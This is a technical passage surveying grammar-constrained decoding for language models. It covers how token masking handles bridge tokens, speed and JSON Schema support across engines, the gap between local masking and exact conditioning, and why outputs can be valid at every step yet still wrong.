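A simple way to avoid misalignment is to allow only tokens that fit within a single unit of the grammar. The output is still valid, but this rules out many tokens the model would normally choose. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, call these bridge tokens and show the effect of excluding them.

In their example, a model has to describe a person in JSON. After the opening brace and a line break, it would normally choose a token that combines a space with a quotation mark. The simple engine allows white space or a quotation mark, but not both in one token, so the model picks a tab instead and continues with unusual spacing. The mask also changes the content, making the third field an occupation instead of the person's gender.

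"Guiding LLMs The Right Way" measures the damage on 400 school-level math problems from the GSM8K test set, with answers in JSON and five worked examples in the prompt. Its engine, DOMINO, has a setting for how many boundaries a token may cross.

| Tokens allowed | Mistral 7B, correct | Llama-2 13B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 41.5% | 15.5% |
| Only tokens within one unit | 30.8% | 0% |
| Tokens that cross at most one boundary | 10.0% | 3.6% |
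| All tokens the grammar permits | 41.8% | 15.7% |

Without the necessary bridge tokens, Llama-2 could not write a list with more than one item, so it scored zero. Mistral did worse when the engine allowed some bridge tokens than when it allowed none, so a partial repair can be harmful. When all permitted tokens were available, both models were about as accurate as without a mask.

Templates cause similar damage. Some systems insert the fixed parts of a record and let the model fill only the gaps. This saves time, but the system has to split the fixed text into tokens without the model, and may choose a split to which the model assigns very low probability. Mistral scored 34.5% on the same problems with such a template in Guidance, and 40.3% with a Guidance grammar that left spacing and layout to the model.

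These losses come from faulty masks, not from masking itself. Suppose a model with greedy decoding would produce a valid record without a mask. Every partial version of that record is a valid prefix, so a complete mask allows each token the model ranks highest, whatever boundaries it crosses, and the output stays the same. If an engine changes such a record, its mask must have blocked a token it should have allowed.

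Rescaling the probabilities during sampling causes a separate distortion, even when the mask is complete. A faulty mask can make the results worse by forbidding one way of splitting an answer into tokens while allowing another. In an example from Koo and colleagues, a model can call either `foo(123)`, with a total probability of 0.6, or `bar(456)`, with 0.4. For `foo(123)`, 0.4 of that 0.6 belongs to a version with tokens that cross boundaries, such as `o(1`. For `bar(456)`, only 0.1 of the 0.4 does. If the engine forbids these tokens, `foo(123)` is left with 0.2 and `bar(456)` with 0.3, so the ranking reverses. The grammar mode of Outlines had this fault in 2024.

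### Speed in current systems

Masking now adds little delay for ordinary JSON, partly because the main processor can compute the mask while the graphics processor (GPU) computes the model's probabilities. They can run in parallel because the mask depends only on the text so far, and the software needs both results only when it picks a token. With this arrangement, Dong and colleagues found that enforcing a JSON schema raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single output, and from 9.0 to 9.2 for a batch of 16.

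An independent test found a somewhat larger slowdown. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured version 0.23 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with two models of 8 billion parameters. A JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. The researchers had predicted that it would at least halve the output per second at larger batch sizes.

A grammar can even speed up generation. Where it permits only one continuation, such as a required field name, the engine can add the text without running the model for each token. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this feature of Guidance in *JSONSchemaBench*. On a set of function-call schemas, Llama-3.1-8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without a mask and 6.4 with Guidance. DOMINO goes further by predicting several likely tokens from the model's earlier output at the same point in the grammar, then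 having the model check them all at once. This raised Mistral's output per second by 77% on the mathematics problems but did not help with C code, which is much less predictable.

As AI agents have become more common, attention has shifted from the time spent on each token to the time spent preparing the grammar. An agent calls outside programs, or tools, and each tool has its own schema for the data it accepts. One request may offer the model hundreds of tools and the next a different selection, so the engine can't prepare one grammar and keep using it. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *XGrammar-2* with 1,908 tools. When each request offered 100 tools at random, no complete grammar occurred twice, but about 80% of the parts had appeared before.

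XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars and reuses them across requests. It uses a version of Earley's parser, which handles ambiguous grammars better than XGrammar's original stack machine, and it computes most masks only when generation first reaches the relevant point. It also shortens rules with large repeat counts, such as a limit of 1,000 characters on a text field, which would otherwise need a separate state for each character. On a large set of real schemas, these changes cut the average preparation time from 4,960 to 5 milliseconds. The average time to produce a mask rose from 46 to 126 microseconds, which is still small compared with the time the model's own computation takes.

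Agents also mix free text with structured calls. XGrammar-2 lets the model write freely until it produces a tag that names a tool, applies that tool's schema to the data that follows, and then returns to free text. In tests with four small models, the constraints slowed generation by at most 6%. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the mask raised the share of calls that fitted their schemas from 52% to 100%, although not every call was the right one.

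The engine in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) recomputes the exact mask on the GPU at each step instead of using a stored table. Each grammar then takes only megabytes of memory, so many fit on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The evidence so far comes from one machine, one family of models and ten schemas.

### Which schemas the engines and services support

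A fast engine is of little use if it doesn't support the features a schema uses. The JSON Schema standard has dozens of features, including limits on the length of a list, patterns for text, and rules that apply only if another field has a certain value. An engine may reject a schema that uses an unsupported feature, or it may accept the schema and ignore that feature.

JSONSchemaBench measures both outcomes on 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software. Geng and colleagues had each system produce one output per schema and checked whether it fitted. The open engines all used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and had up to 40 seconds to prepare and another 40 to generate. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of schemas the system accepted, and the second is the percentage for which it also produced a fitting output.

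| System | Function calls | GitHub schemas with 10–30 fields | GitHub schemas with 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | below 1 |

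The results describe software from early 2025, and several of these engines have changed a great deal since. The results still show why "JSON Schema support" can mean different things. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest schemas but produced a record that fit the schema for only 28%. Outlines failed mainly by timing out, and some list features took it up to ten minutes.

A second test with hand-made cases explains more of the difference. It covers 45 groups of schema features, with records that an engine should allow and others it should block. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 of the groups, and Guidance in only one. But Guidance refused to compile schemas in 25 groups, compared with 3 for XGrammar. When an engine ignores a rule, the model may still follow it, but this is no longer guaranteed, so developers who use such an engine still need to validate the finished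 record.

OpenAI and Google, the two commercial providers in the comparison, accepted few complex schemas, but almost every record they produced for an accepted schema fitted it. Their models were much stronger than the one used with the open engines, so the success rates are not directly comparable. The low acceptance rates do not depend on the model. Customers with large schemas had to simplify them or use another system.

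Developers who run their own models have more choice. llama.cpp has a built-in grammar engine, and MLC-LLM can use XGrammar. XGrammar-2 is now part of vLLM and SGLang, two open systems for serving models to many users at once.

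## Why does masking token by token differ from conditioning on the whole output?

In the egg example, the unmasked model writes the tokens of `{"x": 12}` about 7 times in 100, and local masking writes them about 67 times in 100. The increase comes from dividing by the feasible mass at every step. For any allowed output y, made up of n tokens,

$$q(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\alpha(y_{<t})} = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_{t=1}^{n} \alpha(y_{<t})},$$

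where y<sub>t</sub> is token number t and y<sub><t</sub> is the output before it. The feasible masses in the egg table multiply to 0.107, and 0.072 divided by 0.107 is 0.67.

Conditioning divides only once. The grammar-conditioned distribution, written p(y | G), keeps the model's own probabilities for the allowed outputs and rescales them all by one constant:

$$p(y \mid G) = \frac{p(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y' \in L(G)} p(y').$$

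Z is the probability that the unmasked model produces an allowed output. Retrying until the unmasked model writes an allowed output samples exactly from its distribution conditioned on the whole output being allowed, and takes 1/Z attempts on average.

Conditioning divides the probability of every allowed output by the same Z, so if one allowed output was twice as probable as another without the grammar, it still is afterward. Local masking uses a divisor that varies between outputs, so an output's probability rises more if its path runs through steps with low feasible mass.

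Low feasible mass causes bias only at steps that some allowed outputs pass through and others avoid. If every allowed output starts with the same tokens, and the model gives those tokens low probability, the mask raises the probability of them all by the same factor, so it adds no bias.

### The five-bit example

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the bias with a grammar that allows 17 five-bit strings: `00000` and the 16 strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines this grammar with a simple model that always writes five bits and gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. Without a mask, every five-bit string has a probability of 1/32.

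| | `00000` | `10110` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Feasible mass at each step | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Product of the feasible masses | 1/16 | 1 |
| Probability with local masking | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Probability with conditioning | 1/17 | 1/17 |

Both bits are allowed at the first step, so the mask has no effect there and half of all outputs start with 0. After that 0, the mask forbids every 1, so the probability of each of the four remaining zeros rises from 1/2 to 1. If the first bit is 1, the mask allows every continuation.

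The 15 forbidden strings all start with 0 and have a total probability of 15/32. Local masking transfers all of it to `00000`, while conditioning shares it equally among the 17 allowed strings. `00000` is therefore 8.5 times as probable under local masking as under conditioning, and each of the other 16 strings is only about half as probable. This is the label bias found in maximum entropy Markov models, where the only option at a step gets probability 1 however badly it fits.

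Local masking can also make a model fail a request that it usually meets. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and without a mask it wrote one about 90% of the time. When they applied the five-bit grammar with local masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and the only string starting with 0 that the grammar allows is `00000`, which ends in the wrong bit.

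The two methods also differ under less lopsided grammars. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a uniform model writes three bits, exactly one of which must be 1. Conditioning gives `100`, `010` and `001` a probability of 1/3 each. Local masking gives `100` a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because the first bit is 1 half the time and the next two must then be 0.

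### Weighting tokens by future validity

To sample from p(y | G) one token at a time, a decoder would need the probability that each token leads to an allowed output. If Φ(w) is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the partial output w, ends in an allowed string, then the future validity of a candidate token v is Φ(wv), the same probability after adding v.

The allowed outputs that begin with w have a total probability of p(w)Φ(w). Those that begin with w followed by v have a total of p(w)p(v | w)Φ(wv). Dividing the second by the first gives the conditioned probability of v:

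$$p(v \mid w, G) = \frac{p(v \mid w)\,\Phi(wv)}{\Phi(w)}, \qquad \Phi(w) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid w)\,\Phi(wa).$$

The decoder therefore multiplies each token's probability by its future validity, Φ, and then rescales. When these step probabilities are multiplied along a whole output y, every Φ cancels except the first and the last. The last is 1, because y is allowed and finished, and the first is Z, because nothing has been written yet. This leaves p(y)/Z, the probability of y given that the whole output is allowed.

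In the five-bit example, only one of the 16 continuations of an initial 0 is allowed, so its future validity is 1/16, while that of an initial 1 is 1. The weighted probabilities are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. A decoder with these weights would produce `00000` with probability 1/17, exactly as it would under conditioning on the whole output.

Stolcke's parser performs the same calculation for probabilistic grammars, using the grammar's probabilities instead of a neural model's. Local masking replaces every positive future validity with 1, so it rules out impossible tokens but treats a token that almost never leads to an allowed output the same as one that almost always does.

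If future validity is the same for all allowed tokens at a step, even if it is low, it cancels when the decoder rescales the probabilities, and local masking agrees with conditioning at that step. Alpay and Senturk prove the converse for a single step. If future validity is equal across allowed tokens at every step, the two methods give the same distribution over whole outputs.

Two prefixes can have the same number of allowed continuations but different values. Alpay and Senturk give an example with two allowed strings, `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time, and the probability that it then stops is 10%. It starts with `b` the other 40% of the time, and the probability that it then writes `a` and stops is 1%. Each first letter leads to one allowed string, but local masking produces `ba` 40% of the time, compared with about 6% under conditioning.

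They also use the ratio between the highest and lowest future validity among the allowed tokens to bound the error at one step. If the ratio is 1.1, the probability of any set of tokens differs by at most 0.22 between the two methods. In the five-bit example, the ratio for the first bit is 16 and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

In the weather record from the first section, the schema allows only `"C"` or `"F"` as the unit. If the model almost always closes the quotation marks after either letter, both letters have a future validity near 1 and local masking is accurate. If the model usually continues an F into `Fahrenheit`, F has a much lower future validity than C, and local masking chooses F more often than conditioning on the whole output does.

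### Why future validity is hard to compute

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class, and computer scientists do not expect any #P-hard problem to have an efficient exact method.

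The proof shows that any program able to compute future validity could also count a grammar's strings. If a model chooses each symbol uniformly from an alphabet of k symbols, and every allowed string has length n, the future validity of a first symbol is the number of allowed strings that start with it, divided by k<sup>n−1</sup>. Adding these values for all first symbols and multiplying by k<sup>n−1</sup> gives the total number of allowed strings. In the five-bit example, the sum is 1/16 + 1, and multiplying it by 16 gives 17 allowed strings.

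Counting the strings of a given length that a context-free grammar can produce is #P-complete in general. It is hard because a grammar may build the same string in several ways. A program can quickly count the ways of building strings, but no efficient method is known for counting the distinct strings.

That argument uses a trivial model and a difficult grammar, so it leaves open whether the problem is hard for well-behaved formats such as JSON. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that the problem can be #P-hard even when the only requirement is a fixed length.

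They construct a model that first writes m random bits, which stand for the truth values of m statements. If these values make a given logical formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one more token and then stops. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, since the model only has to check one set of truth values.

Now suppose the output must stop right after the m bits. The probability that it does so is the share of truth assignments that satisfy the formula. For the formula "A or B", three of the four assignments satisfy it, so the probability is 3/4. For long formulas, counting the satisfying assignments is a standard #P-hard problem.

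Nobody would build a language model like this, and the result concerns the worst case. It rules out an efficient exact method that works for every model (unless all #P problems can be solved efficiently), but it doesn't rule out good estimates for a particular model. Pachet and Roy point out that exact conditioning is tractable if both the model and the constraint have a fixed number of states, because a program can then combine the two and compute the totals backwards from the end.

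A neural language model has no such small set of states. Its next choices depend on all the preceding text, so two partial outputs at the same point in the grammar may have different probabilities of ending up valid. Even calculating the probability of a simple ending then requires an enormous sum. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the sum for a ten-token text that ends in one particular token covers about 10<sup>46</sup> sequences.

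### How large is the gap?

If a grammar allows only a few strings, a program can run the model on every valid prefix and compute both distributions exactly. Nie and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the gap by total variation, which is half the sum of the differences over all outputs:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big|\,q(y) - p(y \mid G)\,\big|.$$

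The total variation between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. It equals the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of outputs. In the five-bit example, the set containing only `00000` has the largest difference, so the total variation is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

The measurements for five kinds of JSON record were as follows. In the last column, "c" stands for conditioning and "m" for local masking.

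| Record | Allowed strings | Total variation | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 3 | 0.19 | `error`: 9% (c), 27% (m) |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.42 | type `b`: 1.7% (c), 43.8% (m) |
| Action and target | 18 | 0.17 | smaller shifts across several fields |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.68 | most probable path: `metrics` (c), `api` (m) |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.24 | true flag with code `000`: 1.0% (c), 12.1% (m) |

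A program that reads the status record would therefore receive about three times as many error reports as it would under conditioning. The gap does not depend on one prompt. Across three wordings for each of the first four records, the total variation averaged 0.41, and the smallest value was 0.12.

These records are much simpler than most in real use. Each grammar permits only one way of spacing the record and has no free-text fields, so the complete list of allowed outputs is short enough for the exact calculation. The results show that the bias occurs in a real language model and can be large, but not how large it typically is for a schema with names, descriptions or long lists.

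The paper's most striking figure, a total variation of 0.996, needs even more careful interpretation. Nie and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 samples of balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. These limits allow 988 strings, including the empty one. In a later run, an exact calculation gave 0.99995.

In that later run, the unmasked model had a probability of about 1.4 in 100 million of producing an allowed string, and nearly all of that probability was on the empty string. The grammar-conditioned distribution therefore gives more than 99.9999999% of its probability to the empty string, while local masking almost always produces some brackets. The total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1 because the model hardly ever writes bare brackets on its own, so this result is poor evidence about formats that a model knows well.

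Nie and colleagues also report a total variation of 0.418 for the same brackets, using a toy model instead of Qwen3-8B. The toy model's outputs averaged 5.9 characters with local masking and 2.8 with conditioning. The model tended to open brackets, and local masking did not account for how often an opening bracket would lead to a string that never closed properly.

The bias also occurs without nesting. In another calculation, a model writes 30 bits, choosing 1 with a probability of 0.7 each time, and the grammar allows at most 15 ones. This leaves 614 million allowed strings, and the total variation distance between local masking and conditioning is 0.91. The first bit is 1 in 70% of cases under local masking, compared with 48% under conditioning. Local masking tends to use up the permitted ones too early and then has to fill the remaining places with zeros.

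Speculative decoding, which many servers use to speed up generation, does not change the bias. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. The usual acceptance rule reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, so if the server masks that distribution first, the rule reproduces the masked version. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the outputs matched the prediction for local masking to within a total variation distance of 0.007.

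Özgü and colleagues tested somewhat more realistic tasks with Mistral-7B, using 14 grammars for logical formulas about binary numbers and four for database queries. They compared the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y | G)/q(y)) over outputs drawn from the grammar-conditioned distribution. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it would be 0.47 for the five-bit example.

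The divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.52 for the formulas, with half of the grammars below 0.1, and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the queries. So the bias was small for some practical grammars and as large as in the five-bit example for others. The comparison covered only valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 attempts by the unmasked model. It left out valid outputs that local masking favours but the unmasked model almost never writes, so the true divergence is probably higher.

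### Does conditioning give better answers?

The difference between the two distributions does not show which one gives more correct answers. With the bracket grammar, exact conditioning would almost always return an empty string, which is little use to someone who wants brackets.

Conditioning can also make the right answer less likely because the model rarely writes it in the required format. Suppose the model in the weather example starts the unit with F in 60% of cases and with C in 40%, and closes the quotation marks immediately after 10% of the Fs, because it usually writes `Fahrenheit`, and after 90% of the Cs. Local masking produces F 60% of the time. Conditioning gives F a weight of 0.06 and C a weight of 0.36, so it produces F only 14% of the time and does worse than local masking if the user wanted Fahrenheit.

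In the Mixtral example, conditioning does better because the outputs the model would complete within the grammar are also the ones that follow the prompt. Conditioning recovers the model's relative probabilities among allowed outputs. Whether this improves task correctness depends on how well those probabilities favor correct outputs.

### Can masking make a correct answer less likely?

Nguyen and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict the concern about bias: under certain assumptions, masking the final answer cannot reduce expected accuracy. The proof follows from the formula for q(y). If y* is the correct answer and the grammar allows it, then

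$$q(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t \alpha(y^*_{<t})} \;\ge\; p(y^*),$$

because each feasible mass is at most 1. The probability rises whenever the mask removes a token that had a positive probability somewhere along the path to y*.

The five-bit example satisfies this inequality. The string `10110` has a probability of 1/32 both without a mask and with local masking, so masking does not make it less likely. Conditioning would raise its probability to 1/17. Nguyen and colleagues compare local masking with the unmasked model, which puts 15/32 of its probability on forbidden strings, while Park and colleagues compare it with the conditioned model. Local masking can therefore be at least as good as no mask and still much worse than conditioning. If `00000` were the correct answer, local masking would give it a probability of 1/2, which is higher than with no mask or with conditioning.

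The proof assumes that both versions have the same prompt and the same reasoning trace, meaning the text in which the model works towards its answer. It also assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer, and that an answer counts as wrong if the scoring program cannot extract it in the required format. This last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the task in the five-bit example is to write a string that ends in 1:

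| Method | Share correct if forbidden strings can count | Share correct if forbidden strings count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 16/32 | 8/32 |
| Local masking | 8/32 | 8/32 |
| Conditioning | 8/17 | 8/17 |

Sixteen of the 32 five-bit strings end in 1, but the grammar allows only eight of those sixteen. The mask halves accuracy if the scoring accepts any string that ends in 1, but leaves accuracy unchanged, as the proof requires, if the scoring accepts only allowed strings. Mixtral's fall from 90% to 30% is also consistent with the proof, because the 90% includes strings of other lengths, which the grammar forbids.

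For JSON, the choice of scoring rule often concerns the text around a record. Models tend to put a record inside a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that separates code from ordinary text. Many programs can remove the fence and read the record, but a strict schema forbids it. Nguyen and colleagues count fenced output as wrong, and note that if it were acceptable, the schema would have to allow it too. If the scoring rule were more lenient than the schema, the unmasked model could get credit for answers that the mask had made impossible, and the proof would no longer apply.

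The result is also limited because it holds the reasoning trace fixed. If the mask also applies to the reasoning, the model may reach a different conclusion before it writes the answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on accuracy then can't be determined in general, because the mask may remove both good and bad lines of reasoning. A prompt that asks for JSON can also change the model's probabilities before any mask applies. Based on their experiments, they attribute most of the accuracy differences between formats to such changes.

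The inequality concerns sampling, but most of the experiments used greedy decoding, for which the guarantee is stronger. With the same prompt and reasoning trace, a complete mask cannot turn a correct greedy answer into a wrong one under strict scoring. The mask leaves the greedy output unchanged if the grammar allows it, and strict scoring already counts a forbidden output as wrong.

If the grammar forbids the output that greedy choice would produce without a mask, greedy choice with a mask can still produce an allowed output that is far less probable than another. In Park and colleagues' illustrative probabilities, 0 and 1 are equally likely as the first bit, but the model would almost never stop after `00000`. As a complete output, `11111` is about six million times as probable as `00000`. If 0 were even slightly more likely than 1 as the first bit, greedy choice with a mask would return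 `00000` every time. A decoder could avoid this by finding the most probable allowed output, but Pachet and Roy prove that this search, too, is intractable in the worst case.

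## How can every step be valid and the whole still be wrong?

Biased sampling explains only some of the outputs that are valid but wrong. A decoder that sampled perfectly from the grammar-conditioned distribution would still make mistakes if the model had no chance to work out the answer, or if the grammar lacked the rule that the output breaks. An output can also stay valid at every step and never end. The mask raises no error in any of these cases, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

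### Output that never finishes

Dang and colleagues give the example of a call to a weather service that could be completed at any point but never is. The model fills in the service name and the city, then adds a field called `extra` and keeps opening braces until it reaches the token budget. Their drawing shows bare braces in a row, but strict JSON needs a field name after each one, so the real text would look more like `"extra":{"a":{"a":{"a":`. If the schema permits extra fields, the mask allows every token, yet the truncated output doesn't parse.

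A larger budget doesn't always help. Suppose that after masking, the model opens another nested record with probability 0.6 at every step and closes one with probability 0.4 (invented numbers). Let h be the probability that an open record is ever closed. Either the next step closes it, or the next step opens another record and the model then has to close both:

$$h = 0.4 + 0.6\,h^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is the probability that an output ends. So a third of the outputs would never end, however large the budget. If the model opened records at most half the time, every output would end eventually, though perhaps after the budget had run out.

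Real models usually do better. Dang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write function calls of at most 128 tokens, with local masking and four partial outputs in parallel. About 95% of the JSON calls were valid, as were 98% of the calls in a Python-like format. Only 69% of the JSON calls were correct, so unfinished calls explain at most 5 of the 31 percentage points of error.

Searching for more probable text can make this failure more common. In Kato and Tarashima's test with tight limits, switching from greedy choice to beam search cut the share of parseable outputs from 36% to 4% for Outlines with Gemma2-2B. They suspect that many invalid outputs are very probable. With SynCode, the outputs that ran into the limit had a higher probability per token than the reference records, so a search by probability would not favor the complete record. Masks that also count the remaining tokens prevent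 this failure.

### An early token with only bad continuations

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-word example of this failure. The model's most probable first words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. Of the words it does allow, "real" is slightly more probable than "major", so greedy decoding picks "real". The output becomes "real disaster" instead of the correct "major success".

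Invented probabilities show how this happens. Suppose the grammar allows only these two phrases:

| Phrase | First word | Second word, given the first | Whole phrase | Local masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `real disaster` | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 67% | 4% |
| `major success` | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 33% | 96% |

After "real", the model gives "disaster" a probability of only 0.01, which strongly suggests that "real" was a mistake. But no other word is allowed there, so the mask raises that probability to 1. The decoder can't go back and change "real", so greedy decoding returns "real disaster" every time.

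The model's probabilities contain the information needed to avoid this error, since they make the whole phrase "major success" 25 times as probable as the alternative. Better sampling can correct the error by weighting each possible first word by the probability that the model would continue it to a valid output.

Kato and Tarashima's experiment suggests that such errors can be common. With the same small model and the same budget-aware mask, greedy choice matched the reference record in 21 of 100 cases, beam search in 37 and Monte Carlo tree search in 58. The tree search tries complete continuations before it settles on each token, and scores them by the model's unmasked probabilities. The model could therefore write many of the records that greedy choice missed. The tight limits probably make the gain larger than usual.

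### A conclusion before its material

Suppose a customer orders four folders at 6 euros each, two lamps at 19 and a chair at 45, and the software has to turn the message into an invoice. The schema puts `total` before `items`. The model writes:

```
{"total": 97,
 "items": [{"name": "folders", "amount": 24},
           {"name": "lamps",   "amount": 38},
           {"name": "chair",   "amount": 45}]}
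```

The record is valid and every item is right, but the amounts add up to 107. The model wrote the total before any of the amounts, so it had to do two multiplications and an addition without writing down the steps, and it couldn't change the total afterward. With `items` first, it would only have to add three numbers already in its output.

Adding a rule that the total must equal the sum of the amounts would make the record worse if `total` comes first. The checker would allow 97, because some list of items adds up to 97. After the folders and lamps, which come to 62, it would then forbid 45, the correct price of the chair, and require 35. The invoice would add up, but its total and the price of the chair would both be wrong. If `items` comes first, the same rule would force the correct total.

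*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an extreme example of how order matters. It considers documents that state the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. A program that can write the parts in any order can easily produce such a document by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A left-to-right model has to factor m to continue "The prime factors of m are" correctly, and no efficient method is known for numbers of that size. If the document gave the primes first, the model would only need to multiply.

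Few experiments have tested field order itself, but *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) tested a related change. It used ten model configurations from two vendors on a classification task with made-up category names, whose definitions appeared in different parts of the input. When the definitions were in the schema, adding a required field for the model to reason in before giving the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points, except where accuracy was already close to its maximum.

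*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) calls the underlying problem premature serialization, in which the model has to write the formatted answer before it has finished reasoning. On mathematical tasks, accuracy recovered whenever the model reasoned freely before writing the formatted answer, regardless of the mechanism that produced the format. Models with spare capacity had lost no accuracy. The paper tested prompts, JSON modes and forced function calls, and left constrained decoding to future work, so its results support the explanation but don't isolate the effect of the mask.

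### Biased sampling and a bad target

In the "real disaster" example, local masking fails to sample from the grammar-conditioned distribution, which would have given the right phrase 96% of the time. In the invoice example, that distribution may make a wrong total more likely than the right one, in which case even a sampler that matched it exactly would reproduce the mistake.

A record with a single field separates these two problems. Let the format be `{"answer": a}`, where a is a number that takes up exactly one token. The text before a is fixed; call it w. The future validity of a, written c(a), is the probability that the unmasked model closes the record correctly right after it. Then

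$$q(a) = \frac{p(a \mid w)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid w)}, \qquad p(a \mid G) = \frac{p(a \mid w)\,c(a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid w)\,c(a')}.$$

If the model is equally likely to close the record after every answer, c(a) cancels. Local masking then gives the same distribution as exact conditioning, so better sampling cannot change the share of correct answers.

Reddy and colleagues plot the answer probabilities for the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. Under local masking, the wrong answer 27 has a probability of 0.46, and 28 and 84 are among the other candidates. The rest of the numbers in this table are invented:

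| Answer | Local masking | Conditioning, if closing is equally likely after every answer | Conditioning, if closing is unlikely after 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `27` | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| `14` (correct) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| all others | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

In the last column, the model closes the record only 10% of the time after 27, compared with 90% after any other answer, perhaps because it tends to continue 27 with `+ 1`. Conditioning then accounts for how rarely the model stops at 27. The correct answer becomes slightly more likely, but its probability is still only 0.17.

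Reddy and colleagues explain the error mainly by low feasible mass. They measure how far local masking moves the output distribution away from the model's own, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and call this distance a projection tax:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{1}{\alpha(y_{<t})}\Big].$$

The tax can be high even when the sampling is unbiased. Exact conditioning has a divergence of log(1/Z), where Z is the probability that the unmasked model writes an allowed output, and no method that always returns allowed outputs can have a lower one. Local masking reaches this minimum in the one-field record with equal closing probabilities. The model may be very unlikely to begin with `{"answer": `, which would make the tax high, but all answers share that opening, so it doesn't favour 27 over 14.

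Their second explanation fits the case better. The model's probabilities for the answer, p(a | w), may be less reliable after an opening that it would rarely write by itself. Local masking and conditioning both use these probabilities, so both would be affected.

The format also leaves the model no room to write out its working. Solving the equation on paper takes three steps: 81/3 = 27, then 27 + 1 = 28, then 28/2 = 14. A model that writes these steps can use each result to compute the next. In the one-field record, it has to complete them all before it writes any of the answer. Two of the wrong candidates, 27 and 28, are intermediate results, which suggests that the model often completes only some of the steps.

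If r stands for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, the probability that it arrives at a when it can write freely is

$$P(a) = \sum_{r} p(r)\,p(a \mid r).$$

The sum includes the case where r is empty, which is the only case the record's grammar allows. Conditioning on the grammar therefore keeps only the replies in which the model answers at once. Suppose the model reasons first in 99% of its free replies and is then right 95% of the time, but is right only 10% of the time when it answers at once. Its free replies are right about 94% of the time, while replies drawn from the grammar-conditioned distribution are right 10% of the time. Retrying until the model writes a bare record would also give 10%. Doing better requires changing what the model writes or reads before the answer, for example by having it draft first.

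### A rule that the grammar leaves out

Some requirements link distant parts of a record. A delivery form may contain the customer number twice, once in the address and once in the bill, and the two should match. No context-free grammar can require that two strings of arbitrary length be identical. If the number always has eight digits, a grammar could in principle list all 100 million matching pairs, but once the record is finished, an ordinary program can compare the two fields with one line of code.

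Other requirements concern what the user wants. If a customer asks for two small coffees and the model orders one large coffee, both the correct order and the wrong one fit the schema. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ordering agents that had only a prompt with agents that also had to follow a JSON schema. Semantic accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the agent handled the order correctly, and unsafe acceptance is the percentage in which it accepted an order unsafely.

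| Model | Semantic accuracy: prompt / schema | Unsafe acceptance: prompt / schema |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.0 / 81.3 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.3 / 30.7 | 15.0 / 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 / 36.0 | 13.3 / 8.3 |
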